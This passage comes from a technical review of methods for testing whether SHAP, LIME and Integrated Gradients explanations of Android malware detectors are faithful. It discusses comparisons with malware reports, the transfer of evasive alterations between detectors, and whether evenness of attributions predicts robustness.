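These results cast doubt on the earlier matches. Fan and colleagues' study used malware from 2010–2017 and benign apps from 2019–2020, and Liu and colleagues list it among six studies whose malware was older than their benign apps. `getDeviceId` was among LIME's five most common label-changing features on all five of the malware detection datasets in Fan and colleagues' study. The XMAL study took its benign apps from app stores in 2019, while more than a third of its malware came from the much older Drebin dataset, although Wu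 and colleagues describe most of the rest as recent. Nobody has shown how much the age difference influenced these detectors, but comparing their explanations with malware reports could not have revealed that influence.

### What a match or a mismatch can mean

An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither.

| Explanation | Example | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | A linear detector gives SEND_SMS a high weight, and the malware sends premium SMS | Match |
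| Faithful but implausible | A linear detector gives `Intent.action.MAIN` its highest weight | Mismatch |
| Unfaithful but plausible | A detector reads only the call `sendTextMessage`, but the explanation credits SEND_SMS, a proxy feature | Match |
| Neither | An explainer picks screen-drawing functions at random | Mismatch |

Comparing the top-k features with known malicious behaviour cannot establish whether an explanation reflects the features the detector actually uses. A mismatch may be due to a bad detector rather than a bad explanation, and an explainer that favours familiar features will produce matches regardless of what the detector uses.

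Even the first case needs care, as `getDeviceId` shows. Drebin's explanation was faithful, because the linear detector gave the feature that weight, and plausible, because malware steals device identifiers. But the expert and the detector treated the feature as suspicious for different reasons. A feature list omits those reasons, so the two can appear to agree when they do not.

How much a match should change an analyst's mind depends on how often unfaithful explanations would match too:

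$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

Suppose the detector has learned malicious behaviour, and 90% of faithful explanations match the reports, but so do 80% of unfaithful ones because the feature set is full of familiar names. A match then multiplies the odds of faithfulness by only 1.125. If the detector has instead learned the age of apps, perhaps only 30% of faithful explanations would match, compared with the same 80% of unfaithful ones. A match would multiply the odds by 0.375, making it evidence against the explanation. The analyst cannot know which calculation applies without already knowing something about what the detector learned.

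As a control, researchers could train a second detector on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could not learn what malware does, and explain it in the same way. If its top-k features matched the reports about as often as the original detector's, the matches would be weak evidence that the original detector had learned what malware does. Fan and colleagues mention a similar test by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that the results of some widely used methods for explaining image classifiers did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data.

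### Programmers' attention and more precise labels

The same uncertainty arises with models that summarise code. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, tracked programmers' eye movements as they summarised code, and used SHAP to estimate which tokens influenced language models on the same task. They found no statistically significant relationship between the SHAP estimates and where the programmers looked. Closer agreement with the programmers did not seem to go with better summaries either. The models may use different tokens from people, or SHAP may be wrong about which tokens the models use. Eye movements are also an imperfect record of what people rely on, since a programmer may look longer at a line that is hard to read.

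Better labels would remove some of the problems with using malware to evaluate explanations. Most reports describe a malware family, whose members can differ. Fan and colleagues note that even experts cannot identify every malicious behaviour in an app. If analysts marked the malicious methods or lines in each app, researchers could compare them with the locations of the top-k features, without translating features into phrases. This would work better for detectors that use code than for those that use permissions, because permissions apply to the whole app.

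Researchers could test whether the detector uses the code labelled malicious by removing that code and running the detector again. If the detector still classified the app as malware, the remaining code would be enough for that classification, and an explanation that highlighted only the malicious lines would be incomplete, however well it matched the labels.

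## Do evasions that transfer between detectors follow the highlighted features?

The last of the four tests uses malicious apps that researchers have altered, without changing what the apps do, so that a detector mistakes them for benign ones. It needs no expert account of the malware. Other detectors often make the same mistake, which is called transfer. An alteration that fools one detector should also fool another that relies on the same features, but usually not one that relies on different features. If the attributions are faithful, transfer should therefore be more common between detectors with similar attributions.

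The toy detectors show that this expectation can fail even when the attributions are correct. The "A and B" and "A or B" detectors have the same Shapley values, so their attributions overlap perfectly. Any change that evades "A or B" transfers to "A and B", but removing A alone evades only "A and B". Transfer can also occur without overlap. If one detector uses only A and the other only B, a change that removes both features evades both detectors.

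### A score for how far a feature can move predictions

*Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2021; revised 2023) is the main attempt to measure this for malware detectors. The study used 11,120 Android apps, half of them malicious, described by features like Drebin's. Three of its detectors matter most here: LightGBM, a random forest and a linear support vector machine (SVM), the type of classifier Drebin originally used.

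They gave each feature a score called the accrued malicious magnitude (AMM), calculated from its SHAP values across the dataset:

$$\text{AMM}_j = \bigl(\max_i \phi_{ij} - \min_i \phi_{ij}\bigr) \times \#\{\, i : \phi_{ij} > \bar\phi_j \,\}$$

Here φ_ij is the SHAP value of feature j for app i, and φ̄_j is the feature's mean SHAP value. The first factor is the range of the feature's SHAP values, and the second is the number of apps in which its SHAP value is above the mean. If a feature's SHAP values run from −0.3 to 0.5 and are above the mean in 200 apps, its score is 0.8 × 200 = 160.

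To compare two detectors, Sun and colleagues took the 1,024 features with the highest scores in the source, the detector whose scores guided the changes. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two detectors' scores for those features:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the two lists of scores are proportional to each other.

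This measure ignores direction. Suppose half of 1,000 apps have a feature, and one linear detector gives it a weight of +1 and another −1. Under interventional SHAP, the feature's values are ½ and −½ for both detectors, so its score is 1 × 500 = 500 in both. The score therefore indicates complete agreement, although any change to the feature moves the two detectors' outputs in opposite directions.

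The scores are also never negative, so even unrelated lists can look similar. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Real scores are probably much less even, which would lower the similarity expected by chance, but that chance level would need to be calculated before anyone could call an overlap high.

AMM also describes a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset rather than explaining a single prediction. Sun and colleagues changed the same 75 high-scoring features in two malicious apps. LightGBM then classified one app as benign, but it still classified the other as malware until they had changed 290 features. A feature can therefore have a high AMM score but little effect on a particular prediction, so the experiment doesn't directly test the top-k features that an analyst would see for one app.

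### Nine detection rates

Sun and colleagues used each of the three detectors in turn as the source. They also had a neural network, but did not use it as a source because calculating its SHAP values took too long. Wang (2022), in a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the share of altered samples that each detector still recognised as malware, where a low share means that the changes worked.

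| Source of the scores | Detected by LightGBM | Detected by SVM | Detected by random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.36% | 0.00% | 45.67% |
| SVM | 28.69% | 0.00% | 83.75% |
| Random forest | 26.78% | 0.00% | 39.25% |

Most of LightGBM's high-scoring features also scored highly in the SVM, but many of the random forest's high-scoring features did not score highly in LightGBM. This fits the first row, where the changes transferred better to the SVM than to the random forest. Sun and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how much the detectors' high-scoring features overlap.

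They originally noted one exception to the pattern and attributed it to being unable to change 26 of the random forest's top 75 features. In the final version, they drop this explanation and say instead that all the Android features can be changed.

The other rates do not fit the conclusion as well as the first row does. The random forest detected 39.25% of the samples based on its own scores, while LightGBM detected 26.78% of them and the SVM none. If overlap determined these rates, the forest should have detected the fewest, because every detector overlaps perfectly with itself. Swapping the source and target detectors also changes the rate greatly. The forest detected 83.75% of the samples based on the SVM's scores, but the SVM detected none of those based on the forest's. The overlap between two detectors can depend somewhat on which is the source, because the source determines the 1,024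 features, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In a simple analysis of variance on the nine rates, the target detector accounts for about 79% of the variation, the source for 9% and the particular combination of the two for 12%. The target is therefore the best single predictor of a rate in this table. These figures do not rule out a role for overlap, because a target that overlapped heavily with every source would also show up as a difference between targets.

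Only four of the nine rates are informative. Three pair a detector with itself and so do not measure transfer, and two others have the SVM as the target and are zero. The remaining four come from detectors trained on the same collection of apps. These detectors may have learned the same incidental patterns in the data, such as the age of the apps, which would increase both their overlap and the transfer between them.

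### When the target is easy to fool

The SVM's mistakes are weak evidence about overlap because it missed the altered samples regardless of how the features were chosen. Its detection rate was again about zero when Wang chose features by how often they occur in malicious and benign apps, without using SHAP values.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula that separates a target's fragility from its similarity to the source. For a small change of size ε that is tuned to the source, the increase in the target's error is approximately

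$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla \ell_{\text{target}} \rVert \,\cos\theta$$

The middle term is the size of the target's gradient, or how fast the target's error can grow as the input changes. θ is the angle between the source's and the target's gradients, so its cosine measures how well they align. Unlike the comparison of AMM scores, the cosine accounts for direction, and it is negative if the change would reduce the target's error.

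The two terms multiply, so an evasion can transfer well to a fragile target even when alignment is poor. The error grows by 2ε with a gradient of size 10 and an alignment of 0.2, but by only 0.9ε with a gradient of size 1 and an alignment of 0.9. A researcher who looked only at transfer would wrongly conclude that the first target was more similar to the source.

The third factor Demontis and colleagues identify is how much the source's error function varies when its training data change. If it varies a lot, a change tuned to the source may exploit a quirk that no other detector has. They tested these ideas on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. In the digit experiments, they trained sources and targets on separate samples, which removes the problem of shared training examples. They also warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms, so measuring the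 SVM's fragility requires changing features and counting the mistakes, rather than just reading its gradient.

Sun and colleagues themselves suggest that the SVM may be easier to fool because it is a simple linear model. They also made a more direct check, which supports their conclusion better than the overlap measure does. The SVM's weights are known, and most of the features selected from LightGBM had relatively large negative weights, which count towards "benign". For one malicious app, changing 16 of these features was enough to reverse the SVM's verdict. In an earlier version of this check, features chosen by frequency mostly had weights near zero, and it took 62 of them to reverse the verdict.

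So LightGBM's SHAP values contained some information about the SVM, at least for that app. The main experiment could not show this because it always changed 75 features, more than either method needed. Reporting the number of changes needed for each app would be more informative than reporting a detection rate at a fixed number of changes.

### Transfer to detectors with other features

Some targets do not share a feature set with the source, so the overlap measure cannot be applied to them. In Wang's thesis, a neural network with a completely different feature set still recognised 90.12% of the samples based on LightGBM's scores, as the reasoning behind the test predicts. But in the final version of the study, detectors that use MaMaDroid's features, which summarise the order of an app's function calls, lost an average of 52.5 percentage points and ended at 36.54%. Sun and colleagues point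 out that these features are indirectly related to the ones they changed.

They also submitted the samples to 60 commercial antivirus engines. On average, 32.04 engines flagged the original malware and 22.65 flagged the altered versions. Much of this drop of 9.4 engines could come from altering the files at all, because Wang found that a trivial change to the files, unrelated to the SHAP scores, reduced the number of engines that flagged them by about six on average. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the engines rely on the features SHAP highlighted in LightGBM.

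A result on Windows malware fits the simple account less well. The changes lowered the detection rates of LightGBM, the SVM and the random forest to an average of 35.59%. All four detectors used the same kind of features, but the neural network's rate rose from 77.84% to 99.96%, according to Wang's figures. Sun and colleagues suspect that correlations between the features interfered with the changes. Another possibility is that the altered files were unlike the training data and the network treated anything unusual as malicious.

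### The missing comparison

The experiment used the same SHAP values to choose which features to change and to measure how much two detectors overlapped. It never changed low-scoring features for comparison, so it cannot show that those changes would have transferred less. If SHAP favoured certain features in every detector because of how they are distributed in the data, the overlap would be high and all the changes would fall on those features. Any detector sensitive to changes in general would then make the attributions appear faithful.

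The frequency-based method is a partial control. In an earlier run, LightGBM still recognised 76.88% of samples after changes to 75 features chosen by frequency, compared with 14.36% when they were chosen using its own SHAP values. This is good evidence that SHAP values identify features with a strong effect on LightGBM, the detector they describe.

The evidence on transfer is weaker. In Wang's thesis, the random forest detected 39.99% of samples altered by the frequency-based method and 45.67% of those altered using LightGBM's SHAP values. The comparison is unequal because the first method changed 300 features and the second only 75, but it shows that samples can evade the forest just as often without any information about which features LightGBM highlights.

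A better experiment would keep the source and target detectors fixed and vary only which group of features is changed. The groups would be the same size, and their features would be about equally common in the data. The table gives the expected results under two assumptions.

| Features changed | If the scores are faithful for both detectors | If the target is fragile to any change |
|---|---|---|
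| High scores in both | Fools both | Fools both |
| High score in the source only | Fools the source only | Fools both |
| High score in the target only | Fools the target only | Fools the target only |
| Low scores in both | Fools neither | Fools the target only |

Only the second and fourth rows distinguish the two explanations. Sun and colleagues' experiment corresponds most closely to a mixture of the first two rows. The predictions in the middle column assume that features contribute roughly independently, so redundant features could make the differences less clear.

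Researchers could remove the circularity by using one attribution method to choose the changes and another to measure overlap, or by using the known weights where both detectors are linear. Training several detectors of each type on separate sets of apps would also supply more than four informative pairs and show whether the overlap comes from the training data.

### Flipping a prediction and improving accuracy

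Sun and colleagues also compared AMM with SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which measures how much each feature contributes to a detector's accuracy over a whole dataset. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in error:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

Here Y is the correct label, ℓ is the error, f_∅ is the average prediction when no features are known, and f_S is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. A feature gets a high SAGE value if knowing it makes the predictions more accurate on average.

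Only 26 of the top 75 features were the same under the AMM and SAGE scores. Two random selections of 75 from the dataset's roughly 77,000 features would almost never share even one, so the scores are clearly related. But about two thirds of the features that can most easily change LightGBM's predictions are not among those that contribute most to its accuracy. Most of the altered samples that escaped detection involved changes to features with high AMM scores, and changes to the SAGE features alone accounted for only a small share of the evasions.

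This is another example of the difference between local and global importance, this time in a real detector. A feature can flip a prediction without mattering much for accuracy. For example, a feature that appears in one app in a thousand can hardly affect average accuracy, but the detector may still give it a large weight.

Some of the difference may have other causes. SAGE, as Wang defines it, fills in missing features with conditional expectations, so it can give credit to a feature the detector never uses. AMM multiplies a range by a count, and the range depends on the two most extreme apps in the dataset. A different summary of the same SHAP values could have produced a different overlap.

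Sun and colleagues then retrained LightGBM without certain features. The version without the 220 features with the highest SAGE values detected 80.56% of unaltered malware and 67.3% of samples with changes to AMM features. The version without "fragile" features, those with high AMM and low SAGE scores, detected 87.78% of unaltered malware and 78.2% of samples with changes to SAGE features. The original detector had identified fewer than 15% of the altered samples of either kind. Removing the fragile features gave higher detection rates, but each retrained detector was tested on samples altered according to the other score, so the two rates for altered samples are not directly comparable.

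### Do even attributions mean a robust detector?

An attacker should be able to reverse a verdict that depends on a few features by changing only those, but has to change more when the verdict depends equally on many. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested whether attributions reveal this difference.

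They used two measures of how evenly an explanation spreads its scores. Let r₁ to r_m be the m scores, ordered from largest to smallest without regard to sign, and let F(k) be the share of the total that belongs to the top k. Then

$$E_1 = \frac{2}{m-1}\Bigl[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m} F(k)\Bigr], \qquad E_2 = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

E₁ and E₂ are both 1 if all the scores are the same size. For the four scores 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares F(k) are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so E₁ is 0.58, while E₂ is 0.5. If one of the four features has all the credit, E₁ is 0 and E₂ is ¼.

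Melis and colleagues trained five classifiers on Drebin's features: a linear SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression, a nonlinear SVM, and Sec-SVM, a linear SVM that caps its weights to spread them over more features. They ran the experiment on apps from 2010–2012 (the Drebin dataset) and again on apps from 2014–2016 (the Tesseract dataset). They based their robustness measure on a classifier's error on altered malware, averaged over different numbers of changed features.

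For a malicious FakeInstaller app, the nonlinear SVM's ten highest scores ranged from 3.49% to 10.35% of the total, while Sec-SVM's were nearly equal, at 3.39% to 3.51%. For a malicious app from the Plankton family, reversing the verdict took at least 31 changes with the nonlinear SVM and 39 with Sec-SVM. Whether two explanations look equally even can depend on the measure. For the Plankton app, E₁ was similar for the nonlinear SVM (60.74%) and Sec-SVM (63.14%), but E₂ was 25.84% for the nonlinear SVM and 52.70% for Sec-SVM.

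The next table gives the correlation between E₁ and robustness across apps, using Integrated Gradients attributions. Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, and Spearman's compares rankings.

| Classifier | Drebin, Pearson | Drebin, Spearman | Tesseract, Pearson | Tesseract, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
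| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

All the correlations are positive, but evenness accounts for about 79% of the variation in robustness for the nonlinear SVM on the Drebin data and only about 3% for ridge regression on the newer apps. Melis and colleagues write that every correlation on the newer apps has a p-value below 0.01, but they list the p-value for ridge regression's correlation of 0.18 only as below 0.1. For all four linear classifiers, the relationship was weaker on the newer data.

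The plain gradient was unreliable. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every app, so the gradient's evenness never varies and cannot be correlated with robustness. For the nonlinear SVM, the Pearson correlation was 0.04 on the Drebin data and −0.78 on the Tesseract data. The negative correlation would suggest that less even explanations go with greater robustness. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave results similar to those of Integrated Gradients.

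These results are useful to someone choosing a detector, because calculating attributions takes much less computation than simulating attacks. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the evenness measures ignore which feature has which score. If an explainer found the right set of scores but assigned them to the wrong features, E₁ and E₂ would not change, and neither would the correlations. Robustness also depends on how far an app's total is above the malware threshold, and both measures lose this information by dividing by the size of the scores.

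### Image models and code models

The later evidence on attributions and transfer comes mainly from image classifiers. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares a motion-blur attack with two standard attacks on four classifiers. For each altered image, the researchers mapped the region responsible for each classifier's mistake. The blurred images produced more consistent maps across the four classifiers than the other altered images did, and they also fooled more classifiers. The overlap argument predicts this pattern, but the three attacks alter images in different ways, so the type of change could have caused both the consistency and the transfer.

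*Defense That Attacks* (2025) applies Integrated Gradients to models that have undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on altered images to resist them. Images altered to fool these models transfer unusually well to other models. The adversarially trained models' attributions fall more on meaningful parts of the image than those of ordinary models, and the researchers infer that the alterations target general features that many classifiers use. In some cases, the similarity of two models mattered more. For example, transfer was strong between a small and a large version of the same architecture. Here too, comparing attributions with transfer does not show whether changes of the same size elsewhere in the image would have transferred as well.

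The link between attribution overlap and transfer appears to be untested for code models. Method-naming models would be a practical starting point, because code2vec and seq-GNN both take Java methods as input and researchers have already found key-feature sets for each. Researchers could select methods that both models name correctly, then compare the effects of changing tokens that appear in both sets with the effects of changing an equal number of tokens that appear in only one set or in neither. The key-feature sets come from deletions, not attribution scores, so researchers could check separately whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients ranks the shared tokens highly in both models.
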